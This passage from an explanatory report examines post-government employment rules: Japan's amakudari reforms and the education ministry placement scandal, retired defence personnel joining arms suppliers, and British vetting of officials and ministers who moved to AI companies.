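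The reform did close one large gap. The old ban covered only private companies, but the new rules also cover non-profit bodies such as universities. The old ban would have missed most of the education ministry's managers who took new jobs between April 2009 and March 2016. According to Yamamoto, 41 per cent of them went to private universities and similar institutions, and fewer than 10 per cent went to companies.

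Under the placement ban, serving officials may not give an employer information about a colleague or former colleague in order to get that person a job. They also may not ask about vacancies for that purpose or ask the employer to hire anyone. The ban applies to every employer covered by the rules, whether or not the ministry oversees it. An official breaches it by going ahead with an exchange they realise will probably lead to a job, even if nobody gets one. In one example from the guide, a company that wanted to hire a former official asked a serving official what the former official was doing now. The serving official replied that he had left his last post and probably had no work. Together with other conduct, this reply counted as a breach.

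The ban does not cover posts in international organisations, so a ministry can still lawfully bargain for jobs there. It also exempts temporary postings to many Japanese public bodies, from which officials return to their ministry. Yamamoto found that, in April 2017, education ministry officials on such postings were serving as directors at 76 of the 86 national universities. These directors answered to their university's president but also had to consider the ministry, which would take them back and had helped its officials find jobs after retirement.

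Under the job-seeking ban, officials ranked assistant division director or above may not seek work, while in office, with an organisation affected by their current duties, such as one they inspect or subsidise, or one that has contracts with them worth at least ¥20 million. Sending a CV is a breach, even in reply to an open advertisement or an approach from the employer. The guide describes a temporary official who commissioned ¥20 million of research from his previous employer and then applied to go back there. This was a breach, but it would have been lawful if he and the employer had agreed on his return before he joined the government. Officials can ask for special permission to seek a job if doing so would not harm the fairness of public duties.

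The lobbying ban begins once a former official has a new employer. It covers requests about contracts with that employer and about official decisions affecting it, including questions about unpublished information. The ban is broader for former officials who held more senior posts.

| Former official | Whom they may not approach | Subject | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Staff of bureaus where they worked in their last five years | Contracts and decisions within their duties in those years | Two years after leaving |
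| Division director or department head at headquarters | Also staff of bureaus where they held such a post earlier | Contracts and decisions within their duties in that post | Two years after leaving |
| Bureau chief or above | Staff of the whole ministry | Contracts and decisions within the ministry's remit | Two years after leaving |
| Anyone who personally decided a contract or measure involving the new employer | Staff of the whole ministry | That contract or measure | No limit |

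The last row resembles the rules against switching sides. Ruth recommended the radar contract but the minister signed it, so the permanent ban might not apply to her. An exception also lets former officials do what is necessary to win a contract through open competition, which could allow her to work on the next bid.

Officials who breach the placement or job-seeking ban face discipline, and up to three years in prison if they demanded the job in return for misconduct in office. A former official who breaks the lobbying ban can be fined up to ¥100,000, a small sum for someone on a company director's pay. But asking for an improper act is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The serving official who receives the request must report it.

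### The two new bodies

The Re-employment Surveillance Commission (再就職等監視委員会) enforces the rules. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other members with the consent of both houses of parliament. Former officials cannot serve on it, with exceptions for groups such as former prosecutors and university teachers. This makes it more independent than the British ministries that vet their own staff. Ministries still investigate most suspected breaches, but the commission oversees their work and can take over a case if a ministry clearly cannot be objective. It held its first meeting only in March 2012, more than three years after the rules took effect.

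The second body, the personnel interchange centre, was supposed to find jobs for officials so that ministries would not have to. It opened on the day the rules took effect, and at first it placed people whom ministries had urged to retire. In September 2009 a new prime minister, Yukio Hatoyama, made a statement to his cabinet that led the centre to limit direct placement to staff who lost their posts through reorganisation, according to the centre's own report (官民人材交流センター, 2025). According to its 2018 report, the centre had placed nobody directly since the end of March 2010 (官民人材交流センター, 2018).

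The centre later paid private firms to help people who took voluntary early retirement, and since 2019 it has run a website that matches officials with vacancies. But for several years after 2010, officials were still leaving ministries in their fifties, and the ministries had no lawful way to find jobs for most of them.

### The professor from the education ministry

Daisuke Yoshida headed the education ministry's higher education bureau, which oversees universities and their subsidies. Ogawa (小川, 2017) used information from the ministry and the Surveillance Commission to reconstruct how Yoshida got his next job. On 26 June 2015 the ministry's personnel division asked Waseda, a private university in Tokyo, whether it would hire him. The division sent his CV on 13 July and arranged a date for an interview at the end of the month. Yoshida retired on 4 August and became a professor at Waseda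 on 1 October.

Three days before Yoshida started at Waseda, the division asked the university to hide the division's part in the appointment. In May 2016 the division gave the Surveillance Commission false answers. It then gave Waseda and Yoshida a script, and in August they gave false answers too. In December the Commission decided to investigate the ministry itself, and in January 2017 it announced that it had found several breaches.

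The investigation also uncovered a much larger arrangement. The placement ban applied only to serving officials, so the ministry used Kazuo Shimanuki, a retired official who had spent much of his career in its personnel work, as a go-between. Tamaki (玉木, 2017), another opposition politician, diagrammed how the personnel division gave a retired colleague details of vacancies and of people about to leave, and how he then dealt with universities and other employers.

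Public money may have indirectly helped keep the arrangement going. Ogawa's panels show that a foundation whose nine-member board included four former ministry officials paid ¥3 million a year in rent for the go-between's office. The foundation had received about ¥148 million from the ministry since 2009 through contracts, book purchases and subsidies.

The Surveillance Commission had told the ministry to investigate 37 suspected cases. The ministry confirmed 34 of them and found 27 more, all involving the placement ban. Yoshida's breach of the job-seeking ban brought the total to 62. Yamamoto counted 43 that involved universities. Personnel staff played some part in almost nine in ten of the cases described in the ministry's report, and Shimanuki in more than six in ten. Administrative vice-ministers appeared in four cases. The ministry concluded that staff had been systematically involved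 for several years (The Japan Times, 2017).

The Surveillance Commission's report for 2016–17 (再就職等監視委員会) records punishments for nine current and former officials in January and 37 in March, or 43 people in total, since three were in both groups. Kihei Maekawa, the administrative vice-minister, resigned. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the January penalties ranged up to a three-month suspension, and that the ministry could not punish Yoshida because he had already left. Until the previous September, nobody in the government had faced formal discipline under these rules.

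According to minutes from March 2017 (再就職等監視委員会, 2017), members of the Surveillance Commission argued that the successive senior officials who had built and run the scheme bore grave responsibility, and that the ministry should give more weight to rank than to the number of breaches when setting penalties. That was sensible, because a junior member of the personnel division who sent out dozens of CVs was doing what the office had done for years.

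The case counts both for and against the reform. The ministry had ignored the ban on a large scale and lied to the body that enforced it. But that body, which had no former officials to protect, kept asking questions after receiving false answers and eventually exposed the scheme.

### Was it only one ministry?

Prime Minister Shinzo Abe ordered a government-wide inquiry. A team of 41, including three outside lawyers, sent questionnaires to 6,372 former officials and received 5,535 replies. It also interviewed 285 officials who handled personnel matters and wrote to 165 employers whose hiring looked unusual, for instance because several people in a row had moved from the same ministry into one post. *再就職規制に関する全省庁調査報告書の概要* (2017), the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs' summary, lists 27 suspected breaches but no organised scheme like the education ministry's.

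The inquiry relied heavily on people admitting what they had done. None of the 285 personnel officials reported a breach, but six of the employers gave answers suggesting that officials had helped to arrange a job. Employers may be the more reliable source because the bans apply to officials, so employers have less to lose by telling the truth. The team also found 82 jobs that former officials had failed to report.

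Officials at the Cabinet Office, which houses the Surveillance Commission, also broke the rules. According to its notice of July 2017 (内閣府, *再就職等規制違反行為について*), the head of personnel gave his counterpart at the education ministry a former official's phone number and career history and an assessment of the person's character, knowing that the details might go to a university. A second notice, from December (内閣府, *再就職等規制違反行為について*, 2017), concerned an earlier visit to an employer that was already discussing a job with one of the office's staff. The head of personnel at the time handed over a business card and said when the staff member would retire. The official responsible for each breach lost a tenth of their salary for two months.

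Retired officials were involved in placements across the government, but the inquiry did not treat this as a breach because it found no sign that serving staff were behind them. The Democratic Party (民進党), then in opposition, wanted to restrict the use of go-betweens. Its outline of a bill, *国家公務員法の一部を改正する法律案要綱*, would have stopped serving officials from exchanging information about vacancies and job candidates with former officials. The 2026 guide treats passing information to an employer through a go-between as a breach by the serving official. The guide still applies the placement ban only to serving staff, so a retired official who hears of a vacancy and recommends an old friend has not broken the ban.

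Former managers who take most kinds of paid work within two years of leaving must now tell the government who helped them find it, when and how. These details could expose another case like Shimanuki's, but the government does not publish them.

### The latest figures

The government publishes former managers' new jobs every quarter. The Cabinet Secretariat listed 427 in September 2025 (内閣官房, 2025) and 453 in March 2026 (内閣官房, 2026). Only eight of those 453 people had reported agreeing to the job before they left office. Most officials may wait until they have left, as the rules encourage. But the figures would look the same if officials and employers had an informal understanding and left the formal offer until afterwards.

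The Surveillance Commission checked about 1,800 reported jobs in the year to March 2026, with two full-time and eight part-time inspectors. It recorded two new cases that year, bringing the total since March 2012 to 31. The education ministry alone had 62 breaches, so the commission evidently counts related breaches as one case.

In one of the new cases, a division director at the Patent Office had asked an interested organisation (one affected by the director's duties) about a job, and two higher-ranking officials, one of them at bureau-chief level, had passed on the director's details. This looks much like old-fashioned amakudari on a small scale, with senior officials helping a colleague seek a job. In the other case, a division director at the health ministry had looked for a job with an interested organisation while in office.

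As in Britain, a low count of breaches does not prove that people obey the rules. Some breaches probably come from ignorance. Only about 70 per cent of mid-level and senior staff and half of junior staff said they knew of the rules before they took the 2025–26 online course. But in minutes from July 2026 (再就職等監視委員会, 2026), members of the Surveillance Commission said that officials who failed to check for a conflict of interest should still be held responsible for seeking the job if a proper check would have revealed one.

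### Is there a case for amakudari?

Defenders of amakudari see the later job as deferred pay, an incentive for able people to spend their peak earning years in government and then make way for younger colleagues. Yamamoto accepts that the education ministry's system was a rational way to motivate staff, including those outside the elite. Capable people who started as ordinary university employees could rise to run a national university's administration, and the ministry would then help them find their next job. He also opposes a complete ban on jobs with related organisations, because the constitution protects the freedom to choose an occupation and former officials have skills that those organisations can use. Kato agrees that some movement is healthy, and warns that bans strict enough to end amakudari would stop this movement too.

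But the employers who provide this deferred pay may want something in return. Kato thinks employers more often hope for government favours than need the retiree's skills, and he doubts that Waseda rushed to hire Yoshida because he was a better teacher and researcher than other candidates. He also cites an analysis that found more former officials in industries that later grew slowly, though those industries may have depended more on the state to begin with. The Japan Times notes that amakudari was linked in the past to bid-rigging and price-fixing on government projects by organisations where former officials held lucrative posts.

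Yamamoto objects that private universities can come to look like the ministry's affiliated companies, even if everyone obeys the law. He did not test whether universities that hired former officials received more money. He points out that if they had, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was favouritism or better grant applications by people who knew how the ministry worked.

Both writers think that rules on job-hunting do not remove the cause of amakudari. Kato compares repeated bans to a game of whack-a-mole. He would let officials keep their rank and salary until about 65, so that they no longer needed a ministry to find them work. He would also train more specialists, who could find jobs on their own merits, and reduce the subsidies and regulations that make ties to a ministry valuable. Takashi Nishio, a professor of public administration, told The Japan Times in 2017 that changing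 the seniority system would take a decade or so.

As a quicker step, Yamamoto proposes that organisations that depend on a ministry publish the names of the senior managers they have taken from it, as national universities already do. The public could then see how many former officials a university employs at any one time, including those who left the ministry long ago and no longer have to report their jobs.

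## How does Japan regulate retired defence personnel who join its suppliers?

Japan's defence ministry is allowed to find jobs for most retiring soldiers, although the 2007 reform stopped ministries from doing this for civil servants. Most members of the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's military, have to retire between 55 and 57 to keep the forces young and fit, according to a guide for employers by an association that helps retiring members find work. Pensions start at 65, so a retiring sergeant or colonel has to wait eight to ten years for one. The ministry therefore approaches employers on their behalf, while the law is meant to stop the ministry's suppliers from using such jobs to gain influence.

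### A job service for soldiers

The ministry found jobs for 3,516 people in the year to March 2025, according to its annual results. They included 511 who had been majors or above, 1,843 who had been sergeants, lieutenants or captains, and 1,162 young soldiers at the end of a fixed term. Many of the officers took jobs in which they could not help an arms company. One colonel became a school caretaker, and an air force major became a bus driver. Others went to town halls to plan for earthquakes and floods, or to insurers to assess car accidents.

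The ministry wants more jobs of this kind, and in March 2025 it announced arrangements to place retired personnel in railways, telecommunications, fire services and local government (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, March 7, 2025*, 2025). The forces also rehire retirees on one-year contracts, renewable until age 65. About 1,300 people were working on this basis in late 2025 (Takedazu and Mizota, *Japan's self-defence forces personnel continue to work after retirement age*, 2025).

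A shortage of recruits explains much of this effort. At the end of March 2025 the forces had filled only 89.1 per cent of their 247,154 posts, down from 94.1 per cent four years earlier. Asia News Network's *Japan’s defence ministry to extend reemployment support for SDF personnel* (2026) reports that the law allowed the ministry to help people find work only once, when they left the service. In January 2026 the ministry planned a bill that would let retirees ask for help repeatedly until they reached 65, and it hoped to start in the fiscal year beginning that April. The government's draft budget for that year raised the benefit for early retirees, which should make them slightly less dependent on finding a generous employer.

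In August 2026 the ministry was considering a separate agency to help retired SDF members and their families with jobs and medical care, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Weighs New Agency to Support Retired SDF Members*. The agency could open as early as fiscal 2027. Defence minister Shinjiro Koizumi chairs the committee designing it, which has looked at the US Department of Veterans Affairs as a model.

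In cybersecurity, the ministry openly encourages movement in both directions between itself and private companies. In its 2024 strategy for recruiting cyber specialists, it promised to promote a "revolving door" with companies, Jiji's Japanese service reported.

### Who may get help

The Self-Defense Forces (SDF) Act has its own articles on re-employment, which took effect in October 2015, nearly seven years after the civil service rules. The articles contain the same three bans as those rules: on placing colleagues, on seeking work with affected companies while in office, and on lobbying after leaving. Neither set of rules imposes a waiting period.

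The main difference is an exception to the placement ban. According to the defence ministry's guide to the rules, placement staff chosen by the minister may find jobs for fixed-term soldiers and for career members up to the rank of colonel. Any other serving member who recommends a colleague to an employer breaks the law, even if the employer asked first. The ministry may not find jobs for its civilian officials or for generals and admirals, most of whom serve until nearly 60. They can use the civil service's personnel interchange centre or look for work themselves. Some generals appear in the ministry's placement results, but only because the forces promote certain colonels when they leave.

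Suppose Ruth ran the tender for a coastal radar as a captain in Japan's navy, a rank equal to colonel, and is about to retire at 56. Placement staff can find her a job, but not with the radar company while her duties affect it. During that time, she would also need the minister's permission to approach the company herself. Whether she needs permission depends on her duties on the day she approaches it. If the navy moved her to a training college for her last six months, she could write to the company without permission as soon as she moved, even if her old colleagues were still buying from it. If she were an admiral, nobody in the ministry could approach the company for her, but she could apply to it herself the day after she left.

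Retired defence personnel who join a supplier face much the same lobbying ban as former civil servants. It lasts two years, or permanently for contracts they personally decided. The exception for open tenders also applies, but it matters less in defence than elsewhere because the defence ministry (防衛省) awarded only 7 per cent of its central procurement by value through open competition in fiscal 2025. A second exception, for carrying out existing contracts, probably matters more. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the largest supplier, signed 210 contracts that year. Each gives its staff lawful reasons to meet officials, and nobody outside those meetings would know if they also discussed the next order.

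Two bodies check compliance. The Re-employment Surveillance Commission at the Cabinet Office covers generals, admirals and civilians, while a subcommittee of the defence ministry's own personnel council covers everyone the ministry is allowed to place in a job. The subcommittee's office is part of the ministry's personnel bureau, so for most officers the same ministry finds the job and houses the people who check whether it broke the rules in doing so.

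The subcommittee meets regularly. Five members and eight inspectors attended its 79th meeting in June 2025, which lasted an hour. They continued some preliminary inquiries and chose new cases to look into, but the published summary does not describe any of them.

### Four breaches

The ministry's guide describes three cases in which its own placement staff broke the rules. In the first, the army's recruitment and support section ran a job service for generals, whom it was not allowed to help. Its staff toured the country asking generals about their retirement plans, passed companies' requests on to them, and gave companies information about them 26 times. The section had done similar work before October 2015, in breach of a 2009 ministry directive that already banned placements. One section chief received a 30-day suspension and two members of staff received 10-day suspensions.

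In the second case, the head of the navy's placement section wrote a career summary for a retired admiral, gave it to a company and arranged an interview. As a penalty, the head lost a tenth of three months' pay.

The third case is the most worrying for procurement. A member of the army's supply headquarters wanted to join a company affected by the member's duties, so the placement service could not lawfully help. An army placement officer described the member's career to the company anyway, then gave it a timetable designed to make it look as if the member had applied only after retiring. The officer lost a sixth of their pay for two months.

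The most recent case the ministry has described in detail appears to be one it announced in December 2023. The head of a provincial SDF office had tried to find a university teaching post for a retired colonel who wanted to change jobs. Between March and July 2022, the head and several subordinates approached three private universities, one through a businessman, but none had a vacancy. The army's headquarters reported the matter to the ministry that August, and the subcommittee voted on an individual case, probably this one, two days before the announcement. The head lost a fifth of three months' pay, a heavier penalty than the one for disguising a move to an affected supplier. Three subordinates received smaller cuts. A fourth lost a fifth of one month's pay for giving the colonel's CV to the non-profit association that helps retired personnel find work, which could have passed it to an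 employer.

The planned extension to 65 would address the problem behind this case, since the colonel had asked for help that nobody could lawfully give. But it could also create a new risk, because a retiree might spend three years at a town hall and then ask the ministry to place him with a contractor. The job-seeking ban would not apply because he had left office, and his two-year lobbying ban would have expired. Unless the new law adds a restriction, he could then lobby for the contractor on everything except contracts he had personally decided.

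### Who joins the suppliers

Former managers (most colonels, everyone above them, and civilians of similar grade) must report new jobs for two years after leaving. *自衛隊法第65条の11第６項の規定に基づく自衛隊員の再就職状況の公表について* (内閣官房・防衛省, 2025), the government's annual list, contains 166 reports for fiscal 2024, 109 of them about jobs in companies. People who took several jobs appear more than once. The 2023 edition contains 218 reports for fiscal 2022, 129 of them about company jobs. The defence ministry's quarterly counts for fiscal 2025 add up to 119 company jobs.

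The next table sets the fiscal 2024 reports beside the value of each company's contracts in the following year. It leaves out subsidiaries.

| Company | Reports of senior leavers joining, fiscal 2024 | Central contracts, fiscal 2025 (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 3 | 972.4 |
| Mitsubishi Electric | 2 | 528.4 |
| Kawasaki Heavy Industries | 6 | 330.8 |
| NEC | 3 | 290.2 |
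| Fujitsu | 1 | 136.2 |
| Japan Steel Works | 2 | 64.6 |
| IHI | 2 | 42.2 |

Three of Kawasaki's six recruits had held top posts at the agency that buys Japan's weapons. The agency's former head left in July 2023 and became an adviser to Kawasaki the following April. Its chief engineer did the same about six months after leaving. The official in charge of buying ships left on 1 August 2024 and joined Kawasaki, which builds submarines, on 1 December. Under French rules, he would have risked prosecution if he had handled the company's contracts. In Japan, the move was lawful as long as he had not arranged it while his duties affected the company.

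The list records no job search before departure for most of the generals and senior civilians, but it would not show whether a timetable had been falsified, like the one the army's placement officer devised.

People placed by the ministry often start work the day after they retire. The commander of a naval air squadron joined Kawasaki, which makes patrol aircraft, in this way. Generals usually wait two months or more, though the law does not require a gap, and some do humble work in the meantime. One air force wing commander had a part-time job in the fruit and vegetable section of a discount supermarket six weeks after leaving. He became an adviser to Mitsubishi Heavy three and a half months later.

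Senior officers also join insurance companies, which account for at least 19 of the 166 reports, more than the arms companies Kawasaki, Mitsubishi Heavy, NEC, Mitsubishi Electric and IHI combined. One insurer gave its recruit the title of adviser for the defence ministry, so it probably valued his contacts among people who might buy policies.

In April 2024, a colonel who had led a training unit at the army's engineering school joined Hitachi in a job that the ministry helped to fill. The government's list of senior leavers describes his work there as clerical, but the ministry's placement results describe it as building a network of customers for engineering vehicles sold to the army. Someone who read only the first list would not learn that the job involved making contacts. Making contacts would not in itself break the lobbying ban, which covers requests about particular contracts and decisions.

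The list also includes a senior defence official who left the ministry on 11 December 2024 and the next day became chief executive of the international organisation that runs the fighter aircraft programme of Japan, Britain and Italy. The placement ban does not cover international organisations, so the ministry was free to arrange the move.

### Do the jobs bring contracts?

Opposition politicians have long suspected that they do. *64 retiring defense bureaucrats parachute into top 10 weapons manufacturers in 2014* (Japan Press Weekly, 2015) comes from a news service close to the Japanese Communist Party, but its figures are from the ministry. Satoshi Inoue, a Communist member of the upper house, obtained them in committee on 2 June 2015. *Ex-SDF officers parachute into positions with major defense contractors* (Japan Press Weekly, 2017) takes its figures for 2015 from a document the ministry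 gave to parliament in March 2017. The contract values below come from *中央調達における契約相手方別契約高順位（上位10社）* (井上, 2018), a table of ministry data that Inoue handed out in committee.

| Year | Company | Former defence personnel joining | Central contracts, same fiscal year (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Mitsubishi Heavy | 20 | 240.3 |
| 2013 | Mitsubishi Heavy | 21 | 316.5 |
| 2014 | Mitsubishi Heavy | 28 | 263.2 |
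| 2014 | Mitsubishi Electric | 10 | 86.2 |
| 2015 | Mitsubishi Heavy | 24 | 199.8 |
| 2015 | Kawasaki | 6 | 277.8 |
| 2015 | IHI (jobs at subsidiaries) | 10 | 114.7 |

These counts are not comparable with the fiscal 2024 figure of three people joining Mitsubishi Heavy, because the newer list covers only former managers and the older counts probably include lower ranks. In July 2024, for example, a 41-year-old naval major left to become a test pilot at Mitsubishi Heavy with the ministry's help, but he is not on the newer list.

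The ten largest suppliers hired 64 former defence personnel in 2014, and the year before they had held 62.5 per cent of the ministry's contracts by value. Japan Press Weekly implies a connection between the two, but in Japan, as in Britain, the largest suppliers would probably hire the most people even if every contract were honest. The contracts may also lead to the hires, since a company that has just won an order for frigates needs people who know how the navy uses them.

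Suppliers' contract values and their hiring of retired defence personnel don't move together closely. Mitsubishi Heavy's contracts fell in 2014, when it hired the most people, and fell again in 2015, before more than doubling to ¥453.2 billion in fiscal 2016. An order for 20 patrol aircraft made Kawasaki the largest Japanese supplier in 2015, although it had only a quarter as many recruits as Mitsubishi Heavy. Mitsubishi Heavy's contracts nearly quadrupled between fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2025, while the number of senior leavers joining companies of all kinds was slightly lower in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2022.

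Government policy explains much of that growth. Tansa, a Japanese investigative newsroom, notes in *Relationships between Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Liberal Democratic Party* (2025) that Japan plans to spend ¥43 trillion on defence over the five years to fiscal 2027, 60 per cent more than in the previous five. Tansa focuses more on routes to influence other than hiring retired officers. Mitsubishi Heavy gave ¥33 million a year to the ruling party's fundraising body from 2020 to 2022, and its chairman sat on the ministry's expert panel on strengthening defence. Kiyomi Tsujimoto, an opposition member, called this a kickback system. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, replied that it was natural to hear from the industry. If the company did receive favours, it would be hard to separate the effect of its retired officers from the effect of its donations or its seat on the panel.

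The way Japan buys weapons makes the comparison even less useful. In fiscal 2025, 72 per cent of central procurement by value went through contracts without competitive bidding, down from 81 per cent the year before, and another 21 per cent went through the US government's arms sales programme. Often only one Japanese company can build a given submarine or missile, so it will get the order whether or not it employs retired defence personnel.

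Retired officers can still do harm when there is only one supplier. A friendly official can accept a high price, write a generous specification or overlook a late delivery, and none of this would change which company came first in the table. To detect it, an investigator would have to compare what the ministry paid with what the work cost, and check whether the officials who agreed the price, or their recent seniors, had gone to work for the company.

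## How have these rules handled moves into AI companies?

AI companies hire from government for many of the same reasons that arms makers do. Governments write the rules for these companies, buy their software and, in Britain, test their models before release. Since 2025, British reviewers have published decisions on a former prime minister and several officials who wanted to join the industry. They approved every move in the table below. They placed the heaviest restrictions on the most senior people, although some junior officials left with much more recent knowledge.

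| Person and old post | New job | Gap | Limits on contact with the British government | Limits on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, prime minister | Senior adviser, Microsoft and Anthropic | About 15 months | Could not start any contact for the employer | Strategy, economics and geopolitics only |
| Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff | External affairs, Anthropic | 12 months | No contact for the employer | Not on policies he had worked on, or on government contracts |
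| Simon Case, head of the civil service | Adviser, Invisible Technologies | Over nine months | Could not start any contact for the employer | Not on government contracts |
| Michael Potter, chief digital officer | Advisory board, UKAI | 16 months | Could not start any contact for the employer | Not on matters he had helped decide, or on government contracts |
| Daisy McGregor, deputy director | External affairs, Anthropic | 18 days | None for three months; partial lobbying ban for a year | No specific limit |
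| James Lowe, head of AI engineering | Technical staff, Anthropic | One day | None | No specific limit |

The limits on the first four people ended two years after they left government. All six also had to keep privileged information to themselves indefinitely.

### A prime minister and his chief of staff

Rishi Sunak left office as UK prime minister in July 2024. In October 2025 he became a paid, part-time adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. ACOBA, the committee that then vetted such jobs, explained its reasoning in an *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft and an *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic.

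ACOBA did not consider Sunak's job at Anthropic or Microsoft a reward for his decisions in office. His only recorded meeting with Anthropic was a roundtable with other AI companies in May 2023. He had dealt more with Microsoft and had announced its £2.5 billion investment in Britain. But his government had passed a competition law that could lead to tougher regulation of Microsoft's cloud business, which makes it less likely that the job was a reward.

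ACOBA thought that much of what Sunak knew was out of date after 14 months, a change of government and rapid AI development, though it could not be sure about all of it. It was more concerned about his influence, because governments were still arguing over how to regulate AI. It decided that any contact he started with the government would look like lobbying, so it banned all such contact. This is easier to enforce than an ordinary lobbying ban because nobody has to prove why he made contact.

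The limits on Sunak's advice also went further than usual. He could not advise on public matters if his part in shaping a policy would create a conflict. He had hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and set up the government's AI testing institute, so a strict reading would stop him from advising on much of British AI policy. A looser reading would let him explain how governments think about AI, which may be what a company most wants from a former prime minister.

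ACOBA set almost identical conditions for Sunak's roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, although Microsoft sells far more to the government. An agreement signed after he left office covers about £9 billion of government spending on Microsoft products over five years, while Anthropic had a non-binding memorandum of understanding with the government. The Cabinet Office had suggested barring Sunak from advising clients or investors he had dealt with closely as prime minister, but ACOBA did not make this a separate condition for either role. Such a condition might have mattered at Microsoft, whose cloud customers included OpenAI, with which Sunak had held a one-to-one meeting.

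Booth-Smith left Downing Street in May 2024 and joined Anthropic a year later, according to ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). He had applied for an advertised post, so the job was less likely to be a hidden reward. His work included finding new contacts for Anthropic across Europe, so ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) also barred him from using contacts he had made in other governments and organisations to win business for the company.

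These limits expired in May 2026 for Booth-Smith and in July 2026 for Sunak. Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying by its members still restricts Sunak while he is an MP and Booth-Smith as a member of the House of Lords.

ACOBA set looser limits on the advice Case could give. He planned to advise Invisible Technologies, which trains and deploys AI models for other companies, on attitudes to AI around the world. ACOBA noted in its *Advice Letter* (2025) that he had never met the company while in office and that his old department had no relationship with it.

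Potter's case shows how hard it is to separate advice from lobbying. He was to help shape the policy positions of UKAI, a trade association that advises the government on AI policy. In *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026), the Civil Service Commission, which took over officials' cases from ACOBA, barred him from approaching the government and from advising on matters he had helped to decide. He could still help write positions on other matters for his colleagues to take to ministers. The restrictions ended on 5 November 2026, eight months after he started.

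### Officials who left within weeks

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) decided McGregor's and Lowe's cases itself. McGregor worked on international AI policy and left on 28 February 2025, two weeks after DSIT signed the memorandum with Anthropic. According to DSIT's published list, she had to withdraw from live policy discussions as soon as it approved the move. For a year after leaving, she could not lobby the government for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular, or for funding or contracts for the company.

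But DSIT explicitly allowed her to work on every aspect of the memorandum, and to work with the government wherever its interests and Anthropic's were "aligned". The memorandum covered the use of Claude in public services, so it would be hard to distinguish cooperation from selling. The list does not show whether she had worked on the memorandum as an official.

Lowe left on 1 December 2025 and started at Anthropic the next day with no lobbying ban. That may be reasonable for an engineer who does not expect to meet ministers, but it leaves his promise not to use privileged information as the main protection for anything he knew about DSIT's plans or Anthropic's competitors.

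Imran Shafi, DSIT's director for AI policy, received approval to become chief strategy officer at Nscale, a British company that builds data centres for AI. He left government in June 2025 with a one-year lobbying ban, but the ban did not cover Nscale's work on matters "aligned with government policy". Because the government promotes AI, a data centre company can describe much of what it wants from government as aligned with policy.

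ACOBA treated the time since Sunak had left office as a reason for leniency. By the same reasoning, DSIT should have been stricter with people who had left days earlier. DSIT may have concluded that these people had less influence than a former prime minister, which is probably true, but they may have known more about the details of current policy.

None of these AI appointments led to a new waiting period. Case had already served the three months required of the most senior officials. ACOBA did impose a waiting period on Michelle Donelan, a former technology secretary who wanted to advise the consultancy Fullbrook Strategies on online safety and free speech. According to its *Advice Letter*, ACOBA also considered calling the job unsuitable because it overlapped so clearly with her old responsibilities.

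### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It cannot force companies to hand over their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute relies on companies' goodwill and has attracted skilled people despite paying less than the private sector.

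The AI Security Institute has hired many people from the companies it tests. It says its technical staff of more than 100 includes senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to become a research director at the institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he accepted the job in December 2023 and started the following April, after a break spent partly on family travel. He later announced he was leaving to start a nonprofit research organisation in California.

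The institute's civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts or secondment, come under the same rules as other officials. Suppose Ruth, who is below the Senior Civil Service grades, tests unreleased models there and Anthropic offers her a job. If she has tested OpenAI's models, she probably knows a competitor's commercial secrets and so must apply to her own department for permission to take the job. Any time-limited conditions would normally end after a year.

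The department would not have to publish the decision, because the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* require published summaries only for senior staff. Neither DSIT's list for 2025 nor DSIT (2026), which covers January to March 2026, identifies anyone as a member of the institute, but researchers below the senior grades could have joined AI companies without appearing in either.

Ruth's hope of a job might affect her work differently than it would in a radar tender. AI companies need people who can find flaws in models, so a tough report might make her more employable. But she might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed the company she hoped to join. The institute has a similar reason to hesitate, since the company could stop sharing its models.

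### Osborne and Clifford

George Osborne, a former chancellor, did not need approval under the appointment rules to join OpenAI. UKTN's *Former chancellor joins OpenAI to oversee international projects* (2025) reports that he left government in 2016, so the two years in which he needed approval for new jobs ended in 2018. eWEEK's *Ex-UK Chancellor Osborne Joins OpenAI* (2025) reports that he was to start in January 2026 as managing director of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with governments. Anything confidential he learned about AI in office is surely out of date, but his standing with foreign politicians and officials is probably more useful in that job than such information would be.

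Matt Clifford's case was more contentious because he tried to hold a public post and a company job at the same time. He wrote the government's AI plan and helped create the body that became the AI Security Institute. In February 2025, DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* listed him as a member of the institute's advisory board and the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money.

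On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Clifford planned to join Anthropic, where he would manage its relations with governments outside North America. They agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he recused himself from decisions that might benefit the company. Anthropic announced the job on 2 September. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government about "a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September.

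The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reports that ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic. Both organisations said that Clifford had been kept out of their commercial discussions, and nobody alleged that he had acted improperly. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) objects that British start-ups must now compete against a man who was supposed to champion them.

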